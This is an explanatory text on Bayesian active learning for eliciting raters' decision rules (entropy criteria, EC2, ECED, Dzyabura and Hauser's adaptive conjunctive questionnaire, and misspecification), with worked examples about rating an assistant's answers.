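The first term is the entropy of the answer given what the developer knows now. The second is the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the developer knew the rule. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) uses the same symmetry to score questions about a person's weights. The symmetry saves computation because a comparison has only two answers, while there may be thousands of rules. Dzyabura applies the entropy criterion to car buyers, with approximations that make it fast enough for a survey.

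### Six orders, then a seventh rule

Suppose the developer knows that a rater is lexicographic but doesn't know the order in which the rater ranks harmlessness, correctness and brevity. If the six possible orders are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. In 19 of the 28 pairs of answers, one answer has every merit of the other and at least one more, so every order picks the same winner and the question reveals nothing about the order. Of the other nine pairs, some set one merit against another, like 100 against 010, and the rest set one merit against two, like 100 against 011.

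The table lists what each rule picks. Its last row is for a rater who tallies, which matters in a moment.

| Rule | 100 against 010 | 100 against 011 |
|---|---|---|
| harmless, correct, short | 100 | 100 |
| harmless, short, correct | 100 | 100 |
| correct, harmless, short | 010 | 011 |
| correct, short, harmless | 010 | 011 |
| short, harmless, correct | 100 | 011 |
| short, correct, harmless | 010 | 011 |
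| tallying | coin flip | 011 |

The first case has six equally likely orders and a rater who makes no mistakes. Either answer to 100 against 010 leaves three orders, which reduces the entropy from 2.585 bits to 1.585, a gain of exactly 1 bit. With 100 against 011, the rater picks 100 with probability 1/3, which leaves two orders and 1 bit of entropy. Otherwise, four orders and 2 bits remain. The expected posterior entropy is 1.667 bits and the gain is only 0.918 bits, so the developer should ask about 100 and 010.

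Adding tallying as a seventh candidate, with each of the seven given probability 1/7, changes the best question from 100 against 010 to 100 against 011. A tallying rater sees one merit on each side in 100 against 010 and flips a coin. The two answers are still equally likely overall, so the entropy of the answer is still 1 bit. But one-seventh of the time the developer would face a coin flip even after learning the rule, so the gain drops to 1 − 1/7, or 0.857 bits. No rule flips a coin over 100 against 011, so the gain from that question is the whole entropy of the answer. The rater picks 100 with probability 2/7, which makes the gain 0.863 bits.

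The lead of 100 against 011 is tiny and depends on the rater making almost no errors. If every rule also has a small chance of error, the two questions are equally informative when raters err about once in a hundred comparisons. At one error in ten, 100 against 010 is ahead again, by 0.455 bits to 0.444. The prior matters more than the error rate. If the developer gives tallying a probability of one half and splits the other half evenly among the six orders, 100 against 011 is more informative, by 0.650 bits to 0.5 without errors and by 0.315 to 0.266 with one error in ten.

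### Asking where the answer is least predictable

Uncertainty sampling, a popular shortcut, selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It keeps the first term of the formula and drops the second. In the seven-rule example, it picks 100 against 010 because the two answers are equally likely. It would still pick that question if the developer were 99% sure that the rater tallies, even though almost all of the unpredictability would then come from the coin flip.

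The shortcut is harmless when the second term is the same for every question. This happens if all raters err at one fixed rate, regardless of their rule or the pair. With the six orders and an error rate of one in ten, the second term is 0.469 bits for both questions, and the gains are 0.531 and 0.479, so the questions rank as before. Pallone and colleagues prove more generally that when the noise is symmetric across the options and depends only on which option the person really prefers, the best question is the one the person is equally likely to answer either way.

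Under a Bradley-Terry link, errors are most common when the two scores are close. If every candidate rule scores two options equally, the answer is perfectly unpredictable and gives no information about the rule. This is probably why uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than asking questions at random in a simulation in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). The simulation used a link of this form to generate choices between lotteries, and the task was to recover which of four theories had produced them.

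### The rule, the family or the decision

So far the entropy has been over exact rules. A developer may care only about the rule's family, such as whether it is lexicographic or tallying, and not about the order of priorities. Or the developer may be choosing, for example, which of two versions of an assistant to release, and care about the rule only as far as it affects that choice.

The choice changes how much information a question provides. With seven equally likely rules, the entropy over the two families is 0.592 bits. Asking a rater to choose between 100 and 010 does not reduce this entropy, because a tallying rater and a lexicographic rater whose order is unknown each have a 50% chance of picking 100. Asking a rater to choose between 100 and 011 reduces it by 0.076 bits on average, because only a lexicographic rater would ever pick 100.

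Lindley's aim was knowledge rather than decisions, and *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) shows that the two aims can call for different questions. The paper's goal is a single ranking of options for a whole population, and choosing a question means choosing whom to ask next for a complete ranking. D-optimality, a standard criterion, maximises the gain in Shannon information about all the parameters at once. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia instead divide the estimated difference in utility between each pair of options by its uncertainty, and choose whom to ask so as to raise the smallest of these ratios, which marks the least certain comparison in the final ranking. On synthetic data, they found that D-optimality might be a poor choice when the aim is a common ranking.

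Having a decision to make also gives the developer a reason to stop asking questions. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) looks for the point where further information no longer justifies the burden of another test. That point can come early when test outcomes are highly correlated, as a rater's answers to similar pairs would be.

### Questions that pay off only together

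The question 100 against 010 scores zero on the family criterion by itself, but it can be useful as half of a pair. Suppose the developer asks it and then asks 101 against 011, which compares the same two attributes. A lexicographic rater favours the same attribute both times. A tallying rater chooses at random each time and so switches half the time. A switch proves that the rater isn't lexicographic. Together the two questions provide 0.228 bits of information about the family.

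A developer who always takes the largest immediate gain would instead start with 100 against 011. The best follow-up then brings the total to 0.198 bits, less than the pair provides. With three questions, however, this developer does better. Three comparisons that each set one merit against the other two identify the rater's family with certainty, because an error-free lexicographic rater picks the single merit exactly once and a tallying rater never does.

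In larger problems, ignoring such combinations can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Golovin and colleagues construct a case that one can picture as a rater who may have mixed up the "yes" and "no" buttons. The developer must identify the right family among 1,024. Ten questions would do this by repeated halving, but the developer can't interpret the answers without knowing which way round the buttons are. Another question checks the buttons but reveals nothing about the family. There are also slow questions, each of which asks about only one family and is unaffected by the mix-up. A developer who checks the buttons first needs 11 questions. A developer who maximises immediate information about the family sees no value in the check or the halving questions and works through the slow ones, which takes more than 500 questions on average. Maximising the immediate improvement in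 the developer's best guess fails in the same way.

Choosing questions to reduce entropy over exact rules fails in a different way, because it can miss the question that best identifies the rule's family. Suppose there are 100 equally likely rules, 99 of which belong to one family, and each question asks whether the rater uses one particular rule. Asking about the one rule outside that family identifies the rater's family immediately. But every question removes the same expected share of the rules, so the criterion scores all the questions equally, and the developer may ask about 50 of them before finishing.

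### Cutting the links between families

Golovin and colleagues propose a criterion called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC2, that avoids both problems. EC2 links every pair of rules that belong to different families and weights each link by the product of the two rules' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out the rule at either end. The developer asks the question that is expected to cut the most total weight, and stops when no links are left, because all the surviving rules then belong to one family.

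EC2 assumes that each rule fixes every answer, so a rule that settles some answers by coin flip is replaced with copies whose answers are all fixed, one copy for each possible combination of flips. In the running example, six pairs are ties for a tallying rater, so tallying becomes 64 copies that split its probability of 1/7. All 64 belong to the same family.

With these copies, asking 100 against 010 cuts 75% of the total weight whatever the answer, because it eliminates half the orders and half the copies. Asking 100 against 011 cuts an expected 52%. EC2 therefore starts with 100 against 010, even though that question has no immediate value under the family criterion. This is slightly worse in this small example, where EC2 needs an average of 2.43 questions to identify the family, compared with 2.14 for the three comparisons of one merit against two.

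EC2's advantage is a guarantee for larger problems. Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions it asks is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely rule or copy. In the example, p is 1/448, so the bound is about 13 times the optimum, but EC2 actually asks only 13% more questions than the optimum. The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, the property that a question's expected benefit cannot grow as answers come in. Family entropy lacks this property, since the second comparison of harmlessness with correctness was worth nothing before the first and 0.228 bits after it.

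*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks, where the questions are examples to label and the developer requests many labels at once.

### When no rule can be ruled out

If every rater sometimes answers by mistake, no answer can eliminate a rule with certainty, and some links remain however many questions the developer asks. In *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) therefore reduce the weights of links instead of removing the links. They call this method equivalence class edge discounting (ECED).

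Multiplying each rule's probability by the likelihood of the answer can favor a useless question over a useful one, as Chen and colleagues show with three hypotheses. Two hypotheses, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, belong to one family, and the third, with probability 0.4, belongs to another. Links join hypotheses in different families, and each link's weight is the product of their probabilities. The first question is pure noise, so every hypothesis gives either answer half the time. The second reveals without error whether the first hypothesis is true. Multiplying by likelihoods halves every probability after the noisy question, so every link loses three-quarters of its weight, a total drop of 0.18. The useful question produces an expected drop of only 0.112, so the developer would choose the noisy one.

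ECED multiplies each rule's weight by the probability of the rater's answer under that rule, divided by the probability of the rule's most likely answer. A rule that predicted the rater's answer keeps its full weight, and a rule that predicted the opposite, with a 10% error rate, drops to one-ninth of its weight. A rule that gives both answers equal probability also keeps its full weight. ECED then subtracts an offset so that a question scores zero if all rules give the same answer probabilities.

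Chen and colleagues guarantee that ECED comes within a factor of the best plan that must reach a lower error rate than ECED does. The factor grows with the square of a product of logarithms in the number of hypotheses and the permitted error. It also grows as raters become less reliable, in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate on the noisiest question, so raising ε from 10% to 40% makes the factor 16 times larger.

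The proof covers questions with two answers and requires each question to have the same error rate under every hypothesis. Hypotheses that include both tallying and lexicographic raters violate this condition, because a tallying rater chooses at random between 100 and 010 and a lexicographic rater doesn't. Bradley-Terry raters with different weights also violate it, because their error rates depend on their scores.

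### Tests on theories of risky choice

Both groups tried their methods on a problem much like identifying a rater's rule. They used a person's choices between lotteries to work out which economic theory describes that person best. Expected value theory, for example, multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. Prospect theory gives losses extra weight and distorts the probabilities.

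Golovin and colleagues compared four theories, using lotteries in which a person could lose $10, get nothing or win $10. They used a faster approximation of EC2 that maximises the expected sum of the theories' squared probabilities. In simulations with the theories' parameters fixed, this method identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain did, and information gain beat random questions. When the parameters could vary over a small range, information gain did marginally better than the approximation. Real people's parameters are usually uncertain, so the second result is probably the better guide.

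Golovin and colleagues then asked 11 people 30 questions each, chosen this way, and paid each person based on one of their choices. Expected value theory was the best fit for most of them. The paper reports seven out of ten, but it also counts two people under prospect theory and one under each of the other two theories, which makes eleven. Golovin and colleagues call the results preliminary, and with so few people, the results are better evidence about whether the procedure can run in real time than about how common each theory is.

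Chen and colleagues used six theories: expected value, expected utility with constant relative risk aversion, prospect theory, cumulative prospect theory, and two that weigh statistical moments of the payoffs, such as mean and spread. The pool held about 16,000 pairs of lotteries. Over 1,000 simulated trials, ECED did about as well as the version that multiplies by likelihoods, so the flaw in the three-hypothesis example did not visibly hurt performance here. A method that reduced entropy over the exact parameters of the theories did much worse. (Chen and colleagues call this method uncertainty sampling, but it differs from asking the question with the least predictable answer.) They explain that its questions were used to narrow down the parameters rather than to identify the true theory.

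A second simulation tested learning preferences from pairwise comparisons, with 20 possible targets. ECED consistently beat every alternative, and multiplying by likelihoods did poorly. ECED reached zero error after about 12 questions when answers were nearly error-free, but needed many more when they were noisier.

These tests support choosing questions with the family in mind, but every theory in both studies gives each lottery a score and predicts a preference for the higher-scoring one. Telling a lexicographic rater from a steep additive one may be harder, because the two can make the same choice on every available pair. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover their own simulation, because the errors they generated depend on the difference between a theory's scores for the two lotteries.

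### Looking further ahead

Every method above is greedy, meaning it scores a question only by its immediate effect. A pool of 1,000 profiles yields about 500,000 pairs, so planning even two questions ahead involves some 500 billion combinations of a first question, an answer and a second question. Golovin and colleagues note that finding the best full plan is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

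Greedy selection is often close to optimal. With the six lexicographic orders, a developer who starts with 100 against 010 needs 2.67 questions on average to find the order. Starting with 100 against 011 gives 0.082 bits less information from the first question, but the average is still 2.67 because the four orders that usually remain can be split evenly twice. No plan can achieve a lower average with six equally likely candidates and two possible answers per question. More generally, when raters make no errors and the goal is to find the exact rule, the greedy plan needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is again the smallest prior probability.

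Greedy selection also has a guarantee when the developer has to choose all the questions in advance. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds on Information Gain* (2016) shows that adding questions greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information gain of the best set of the same size, less a small error from estimating the entropies. The guarantee requires the answers to be independent once the hidden state is known. This holds if the hidden state is the rater's exact rule and slips are independent. It fails if the hidden state is only the family of rules, because a lexicographic rater's answers to 100 against 010 and 101 against 011 always agree. According to *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), greedy methods for more general probabilistic models have no theoretical guarantees.

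Pallone and colleagues obtain the strongest result, for a rater whose preferences are a weighted sum. They show that under certain conditions, greedily reducing entropy is optimal for any number of questions. With a fixed error rate of 10%, for example, a comparison can gain at most 0.531 bits. If the developer can always construct a pair that the rater is equally likely to answer either way, every question gains that maximum, so planning ahead cannot gain more.

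These conditions are hard to meet. The developer must be free to set attributes to any value, which a finite list of profiles doesn't allow. Even with the six lexicographic orders, the first answer leaves three equally likely orders, which can't be split in half. The noise must also depend only on which option the rater truly prefers. A Bradley-Terry rater violates this because the noise also depends on how close the options' scores are, so the evenly split questions may be the ones where the rater is nearly guessing.

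Lower entropy also doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. Pallone and colleagues prove that a developer can't keep reducing prediction errors without reducing entropy, but they don't prove that reducing entropy reduces errors, and their bound is uninformative when the choice to predict has only two options. They therefore simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers, in which a reader picked the truly preferred paper with probability 0.7 and otherwise chose at random. They compared entropy reduction with a method that chooses each question to minimise the next prediction error. The two methods performed about equally well at reducing both entropy and prediction error. The entropy method needs far less computation. With two-option questions, it could search among 149 papers with the computation the other method needs for 15.

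## An adaptive questionnaire for conjunctive rules, tested on simulated raters

The methods described so far keep a probability for every candidate rule, which is easy with seven rules. But a product with four attributes at four levels each has 16 aspects, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those into acceptable and unacceptable. Online survey respondents will wait only about a second for the next question. To choose questions that quickly, Dzyabura and Hauser (2011), in *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, built a questionnaire that approximates the probabilities. As far as they knew, it was the first near-optimal adaptive method for non-compensatory rules. The study is also the second chapter of Dzyabura's thesis.

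The rater sees one profile at a time and says whether they would consider it, so the questionnaire can identify only which aspects the rater accepts.

### Marking each aspect as acceptable or not

Dzyabura and Hauser write a rule as a list of marks, +1 for each acceptable aspect and −1 for each unacceptable one. The assistant's answers in the earlier examples have six possible aspects: harmless, harmful, correct, wrong, short and long. A conjunctive rater who requires harmlessness and correctness but ignores length has −1 for "harmful" and "wrong" and +1 for the other four. This rater accepts a profile if every aspect in it has a +1, whereas a disjunctive rater accepts a profile if at least one aspect does.

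Raters also make mistakes, and the algorithm allows for two kinds. A false positive is a yes to a profile that the rater's rule rejects, and has probability ε₁. A false negative is a no to a profile that the rule accepts, and has probability ε₂. The likelihood of a yes is therefore

P(yes | rule) = 1 − ε₂ if the rule accepts the profile, and ε₁ if it does not.

The two error rates can differ a lot. Suppose a rater checks the four aspects of a profile one by one and misjudges each with probability 1.3%. The rater wrongly rejects an acceptable profile if any check goes wrong, which happens about 5% of the time. To accept a profile with one unacceptable aspect, the rater has to misjudge that aspect and get the other three right, which happens a little over 1% of the time. With two unacceptable aspects, the chance is below 0.02%.

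The developer must set both rates before the survey starts, because the algorithm uses them to choose questions. Dzyabura and Hauser treat the rates as settings to tune. Huang and Luo (2016), in *Consumer Preference Elicitation of Complex Products*, consider this a weakness because it makes the rates the same for every person and every question. Their own method, which fits additive weights, estimates the possibility of error as the answers come in.

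### Why the rater starts by building a profile

The first question asks the rater to build a profile they would consider by choosing one level of each attribute from a menu. It starts this way because an acceptance is much more informative than a rejection. When a conjunctive rater accepts a profile, all its aspects are acceptable, apart from errors, whereas a rejection shows only that at least one aspect is unacceptable, but not which one.

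Suppose there are four attributes with four levels each, and each of the 16 aspects is acceptable with probability 1/2. A rater then accepts a profile picked at random with probability 1/16. An acceptance provides 4 bits of information and a rejection only 0.09, so the question yields 0.34 bits on average. Some raters would take far longer than others to accept a first profile. A rater with only one acceptable level for each attribute accepts just one of the 256 profiles, and a developer who showed them in random order would need about 128 questions on average to find it.

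Asking a rater to build an acceptable profile produces the first acceptance immediately. Because the question has 256 possible answers, it can yield more than one bit, which is the most a yes-or-no question can yield. Dzyabura and Hauser report that in extensive pretests people could build such a profile accurately, and that people with a single conjunctive rule found it hard to build a second one.

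The first answer also lets the developer tailor the starting probabilities to the rater. With earlier data on which brands people tend to consider together, the developer can use the brand in the profile to adjust the odds for all the others. Dzyabura and Hauser also describe a version that takes these odds from earlier raters who built similar profiles.

### Sixteen probabilities instead of 65,536

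After each answer, the developer should in principle update the probability of every rule. Dzyabura and Hauser instead keep one probability for each aspect, the chance that it is acceptable, and treat the aspects as independent. With 16 aspects, they update 16 numbers instead of 65,536. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with the closest member of a simpler family.

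The drawback is that the algorithm can't record how the acceptability of one aspect depends on that of another. Suppose a rater has built 110, so that "harmless", "correct" and "long" are acceptable, while "harmful" and "wrong" each have a 1/2 probability of being acceptable. The developer asks about 000, an answer that is harmful, wrong and long, and the rater rejects it. Now it is equally likely that only "harmful" is acceptable, that only "wrong" is, or that neither is. Each therefore has a 1/3 probability of being acceptable, but they can't both be. Treating these probabilities as independent would still give a 1/9 chance that both are acceptable.

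Dzyabura and Hauser reduce this problem with belief propagation, which re-examines all the rater's answers after every question. For each aspect, the algorithm computes the probability of those answers if the aspect were acceptable and if it were not, using the current probabilities of the other aspects. It then applies Bayes' theorem, moves on to the next aspect, and repeats the round until no probability changes by more than 0.001. In their experience, 95.6% of runs converged within 20 rounds.

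In the example, let q be the current probability that "wrong" is acceptable. If "harmful" is acceptable, the rater rejects 000 only if "wrong" is not, which has probability 1 − q. If "harmful" is unacceptable, the rater is certain to reject it. Starting from even odds, the updated probability for "harmful" is

(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + 1].

With q at 1/2 this gives 1/3, the exact answer. But the same calculation lowers q to 1/3, so the second round gives 0.4, the third 0.375, and the probabilities settle at about 0.38. The small error arises because the algorithm counts one rejection twice. The rejection makes "wrong" look less acceptable, and the algorithm then attributes less of that same rejection to "harmful".

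The next answer can correct this. If the rater accepts 010, which is harmful but correct, then "harmful" is acceptable. The algorithm then revisits the earlier rejection of 000, which only "wrong" can now explain, and the probability that "wrong" is acceptable falls to zero. This happens without the rater judging a second wrong answer. Dzyabura and Hauser acknowledge that the approximation is not guaranteed to work well for this problem, and they rely on tests to find out whether it does.

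### Choosing the next question

For each candidate profile, the algorithm calculates how a yes or a no would change the probabilities, then computes the expected posterior entropy described earlier by summing the entropies of the individual aspects. A developer who cares more about some aspects can give them more weight in the sum.

For the rater who built 110, "harmful" and "wrong" are each equally likely to be acceptable or not, so the total uncertainty is 2 bits. The developer gains nothing by asking about 110 again. Asking about 010 settles "harmful" with either answer and leaves 1 bit. Asking about 000 leaves an expected 1.4 bits, because the rater accepts it only if both aspects are acceptable. A yes would therefore settle both, but its probability is only 1/4. Dzyabura and Hauser work through a case of this form to show that the best question is one the rater is equally likely to answer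 yes or no.

The sum of separate entropies slightly overstates the uncertainty that remains after a rejection, again because it ignores dependencies between aspects. The true expected entropy after asking about 000 is 1.19 bits. This overstatement makes the algorithm undervalue questions that test several uncertain aspects together, although it still makes the right choice in this case.

The algorithm can compute the expected entropy for every profile when there are only 256. The car survey that later used it had 357,210 profiles, so Dzyabura and Hauser computed the expected entropy only for the 1,000 whose chance of acceptance was closest to one half. This shortlist is a form of uncertainty sampling, which is harmless when every question is equally noisy. Questions are equally noisy here if false positives and false negatives are equally likely, as they were under that survey's settings.

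A developer who reuses the answers to fit an additive reward faces a different risk. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) found that when surveys estimate additive weights using questions whose options have nearly equal estimated utility, the weights are biased, with small ones too large relative to big ones. Dzyabura and Hauser compare their shortlist with this kind of balancing. They estimate which aspects are acceptable, not weights, so the bias may not affect their own results.

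The algorithm is greedy, like most of the methods in the previous section. Dzyabura and Hauser also programmed a version that plans two questions ahead. With 256 profiles it took more than 13 minutes between questions, and the improvement in recovery was negligible.

### When to stop, and how to look for a second rule

The simplest rule is to stop the questionnaire after a fixed number of questions. Dzyabura and Hauser also suggest stopping once the expected reduction in entropy has stayed below some threshold for two or more questions, but they left that rule for others to test.

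Some raters have several complete sets of requirements, so the algorithm can start again after it stops. It prompts the rater to build another acceptable profile, substantially different from those they have already accepted. If they can, the algorithm searches for the rule behind that profile in the same way. If not, the survey ends.

### How many questions the simulated raters had to answer

Dzyabura and Hauser tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated raters, with four attributes at four levels each. They drew each rater's marks at random, so that every aspect had even odds of being acceptable. (Under this procedure, about 23% of rules would have no acceptable level for at least one attribute. A rater with such a rule accepts nothing and can't build an acceptable profile, and Dzyabura and Hauser don't describe how they handled these cases.)

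Dzyabura and Hauser compared the adaptive questions with three other sets. Random questions show profiles drawn by chance. Market-based questions show profiles drawn in proportion to their simulated market shares. The orthogonal design is a fixed list of 32 profiles that balances the levels of different attributes against one another so that an additive model can separate their effects. Dzyabura and Hauser applied their own estimation method to all the answers, so differences in the results come from the questions.

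The measure of recovery is the percentage of uncertainty explained, or U², which divides the information gained about the rater's true marks by the initial entropy. For an aspect that starts at even odds, the information gained is log₂(p / 0.5), where p is the final probability the algorithm gives the true mark. A p of 1 gives 1 bit and a p of 0.1 gives −2.3 bits, so confident mistakes lower the score heavily. A score of 100% means perfect recovery. A score of 75% could mean that the developer is certain about 12 of the 16 aspects and has learned nothing about the other four, or that the true mark has a probability of 0.84 for every aspect. U² does not measure the share of the rater's answers that the developer could predict.

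When raters made no errors, the adaptive questions came close to the theoretical limit. With 16 aspects, each equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable, there are 16 bits of uncertainty about the rater's rule. The rater builds a profile of four acceptable aspects, which removes 4 bits. Each later yes-or-no answer can remove at most 1 bit, so even a perfect method needs 12 more questions on average. The algorithm found the rule in about 13.

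The table shows how many questions each method needed to match the recovery from the 32 orthogonal questions. The counts leave out the opening question.

| Condition | Recovery from 32 orthogonal questions | Adaptive | Random | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 76.1% | 9 | 40 | 39 |
| Errors in answers | 53.6% | 11 | 38 | 38 |
| Poor priors | 50.4% | 6 | 42 | 41 |

The nine questions in the first row are the fewest possible. At one bit per question, the opening answer and eight more would explain 75% of the uncertainty, just short of the target, and a ninth would bring the total to 81%.

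### How much the opening question contributes

Part of the adaptive method's lead comes from its opening question, because it alone began with a profile that the rater had built. Dzyabura and Hauser therefore also gave the opening answer to a non-adaptive method, which then needed about 30 questions to reach 76%. (The article describes these 30 questions as market-based and a chart in Dzyabura's thesis labels them random, but the two kinds perform almost identically.) The opening question reduces the number of questions needed from about 40 to 30, and choosing the later questions better reduces it from 30 to 9.

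The two gains are hard to separate completely, because the later questions build on the opening answer. A random profile shares only one aspect, on average, with the profile the rater built. The rater accepts a random profile about 15% of the time, and a rejection could come from any of several aspects. The algorithm can instead keep three aspects it knows are acceptable and change the fourth, so that a rejection has only one possible cause. Without an accepted profile, it would have to begin with questions that yield 0.34 bits. Dzyabura and Hauser didn't report how adaptive questions perform without the opening one.

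The study also did not test a fixed list of questions based on the rater's opening answer. The developer could take the profile the rater built, swap in each of the 12 other levels one at a time, and ask about each result. Each answer would settle one aspect, so these 12 questions would identify the whole rule. That is one fewer question than the adaptive method needed, and the developer could write all 12 as soon as the rater had built the first profile. The large gain over random questions in the error-free simulation therefore does not prove that adapting to each answer helps.

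Reacting to answers is more useful when the rater finds most aspects acceptable. Suppose nine in ten are. Changing one aspect of the built profile then provides only 0.47 bits, because the developer can usually guess the answer, while changing four at once provides 0.93 bits. If the rater accepts, the developer learns that all four are acceptable. After a rejection, the developer has to find out which changes caused it, and the best next question depends on each answer. If the rater instead finds nine aspects in ten unacceptable, combining changes only makes a rejection more certain, and the fixed list is again hard to beat.

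### Errors and poor priors

Errors in the answers reduced recovery after 13 adaptive questions from 100% to 55.5%. The simulated raters wrongly rejected acceptable profiles 5% of the time, and false positives resulted from the same rate of errors on single aspects. About 7 bits of uncertainty remained, equivalent to 140 equally likely rules. The number of questions needed to explain half the uncertainty varied widely among raters, with a mean of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 8.7.

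These error rates don't seem to account for the whole loss. If the developer asked the 12 one-change questions and knew the error rates, each answer would still provide about 0.81 bits, and recovery would be about 86%. Dzyabura and Hauser don't explain the gap. One possible cause is that a wrong answer misdirects later questions. Huang and Luo describe this danger for adaptive surveys in general, and point out that early errors do much more harm than late ones. The approximation may also become too confident after a mistake, which U² penalizes heavily.

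The adaptive questionnaire still needed only 11 answers, compared with 38 for the alternatives. But the target for every method in that row is only 53.6%, so the comparison doesn't show that 11 questions are enough to learn a rule from people who make mistakes.

In the row for poor priors, Dzyabura and Hauser started the algorithm from probabilities that were off by a random amount of up to 0.1. Six adaptive questions were enough to match the 32 orthogonal ones. This is fewer than the nine in the first row only because the poor priors hurt the orthogonal questions badly, which lowered the target to 50.4%. Dzyabura and Hauser conclude that adaptive questions are more robust to such bias.

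Data from earlier raters can partly compensate for poor priors. Dzyabura and Hauser ran half the simulated raters with poor priors, then used the estimated rules to set the starting probabilities for the other half, matching raters on two attributes of the profiles each rater had built. Recovery was 17.8% higher on average in the second half. This works to the extent that raters who build similar profiles also have similar rules.

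### Raters with two sets of requirements

Another test used raters who accept a profile if it meets either of two sets of requirements. Every method started with two profiles that the rater had built, one for each set, and used half of its 32 questions on each. Adaptive questions recovered 80.0% and random questions 34.5%. Because every method had the same opening answers, this comparison isolates the effect of how later questions were chosen better than the table does.

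According to Dzyabura and Hauser, the difference arises because one set of requirements interferes with learning the other. A rater may accept a random profile because it meets the second set, and a developer trying to learn the first set would then wrongly conclude that the profile's aspects are acceptable under the first set as well. Adaptive questions stay close to one of the built profiles, so this mistake happens less often.

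The test used sets of requirements that did not overlap, and gave each method one built profile from each set. When sets overlap, the procedure can reach the wrong rule even if the rater makes no mistakes. For example, the earlier rater who accepts answers that are "harmless and correct, or harmless and short" accepts 111, 110 and 101. Suppose this rater starts by building 111. With even odds on the remaining aspects, the algorithm changes one property at a time. The rater rejects 011, accepts 101 because it is harmless and short, and accepts 110 because it is harmless and correct. The algorithm infers that the rater requires only harmlessness, and wrongly predicts that they will accept 100. It then asks for an acceptable answer unlike those so far, but the rater has already accepted all three, so the survey ends with the wrong rule and no uncertainty left.

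### Rivals missing from the simulations

Every simulated rater used a rule from the family that the algorithm assumes, and any errors were of the kind it allows for. The results therefore show that good questions can identify a conjunctive rule when a rater uses one, but not how many people use such rules or what the algorithm would infer about a rater who weighs attributes against each other.

The competing question sets were also easy to beat, since none of them used the rater's earlier answers to choose the next question. Adaptive methods for additive weights already existed. For example, *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) describes one in which people choose among several profiles at a time. Dzyabura and Hauser expected such methods to explore non-compensatory rules inefficiently, but did not include one in the simulations.

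Huang and Luo later compared their adaptive method with Dzyabura and Hauser's on simulated raters. Their method fits additive weights to a rater's answers and chooses each question to cut the range of possible weights roughly in half. Even when the simulated raters used conjunctive rules, the fitted weights predicted well which profiles they would consider. This is expected, because an additive score with a cut-off can reproduce any conjunctive rater's approvals. Huang and Luo describe the weights as an approximation of such a rater's rule and suggest that their method could complement or replace Dzyabura and Hauser's.

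## Simulated raters whose rule the model leaves out

Real raters, unlike Dzyabura and Hauser's simulated ones, may use a rule that the questionnaire doesn't allow for. Misspecification means that no model the developer considers matches how the rater decides. It matters more in active elicitation than elsewhere, because the developer uses the same wrong models both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

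Suppose a developer considers only two sets of weights for harmless, correct and short, (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 1, 1), and gives each probability 1/2. Under either set, the modeled rater picks the answer with the higher score and flips a coin if the scores tie. The actual rater is lexicographic, with the order harmless, correct, short, and never makes a mistake.

Only four of the 28 pairs can distinguish the two candidates: 100 against 010, 100 against 001, 110 against 011, and 101 against 011. In each pair the two answers have the same number of merits, but only one is harmless. A rater with equal weights would choose either with equal probability, and a rater with the extra half point would always choose the harmless one. Each of these questions has an information gain of 0.311 bits at the start, and the other 24 have none, so the developer keeps asking these four.

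The rater picks the harmless answer every time, and each choice doubles the odds in favour of 1.5, 1 and 1. The probability of those values is 94% after four answers and 99.9% after ten. By then the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.01, so the survey has gone very well by the developer's measure.

But these weights give 011 a score of 2 and 100 a score of 1.5, so the model predicts that the rater will always choose the harmful answer in that pair, when in fact the rater never does. This is the only pair for which a single answer would contradict both candidates, but the developer never asks about it because both candidates predict the same answer, which makes its information gain zero.

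On average, the model still predicts 93% of the 28 pairs correctly. Its one outright error is on the pair that sets harmlessness against everything else. An assistant trained on this reward would gain half a point by replacing a harmless answer with a harmful one that is correct and short.

Asking the missing question would not be enough to correct the weights. Suppose the developer allows for mistakes in one answer in ten. Under both candidate sets of weights, the rater then has a 10% chance of picking 100 over 011. Five such picks in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under either candidate, but they don't change the odds between the two, because Bayes' theorem compares the candidates only with each other. With a Bradley-Terry link, the weights 1, 1 and 1 give 100 a 27% chance and the weights 1.5, 1 and 1 give it 38%. Each time the rater picks 100, the developer therefore becomes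 more confident in the second set of weights, even though it still predicts that the rater will pick 011.

### Active learning bias

Random questions would have led this developer to the same weights, because 1.5, 1 and 1 is the better of the two candidates. The problem was the list of candidates. But active elicitation can itself lead a developer to a worse model than random questions would have found in the same list.

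Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) study this second problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. Active learning bias occurs when a model trained on adaptively chosen questions has a higher expected loss than the best model in its class. The loss is an average over the questions whose answers the developer wants to predict, and the bias of interest is the part that remains no matter how many questions the developer asks.

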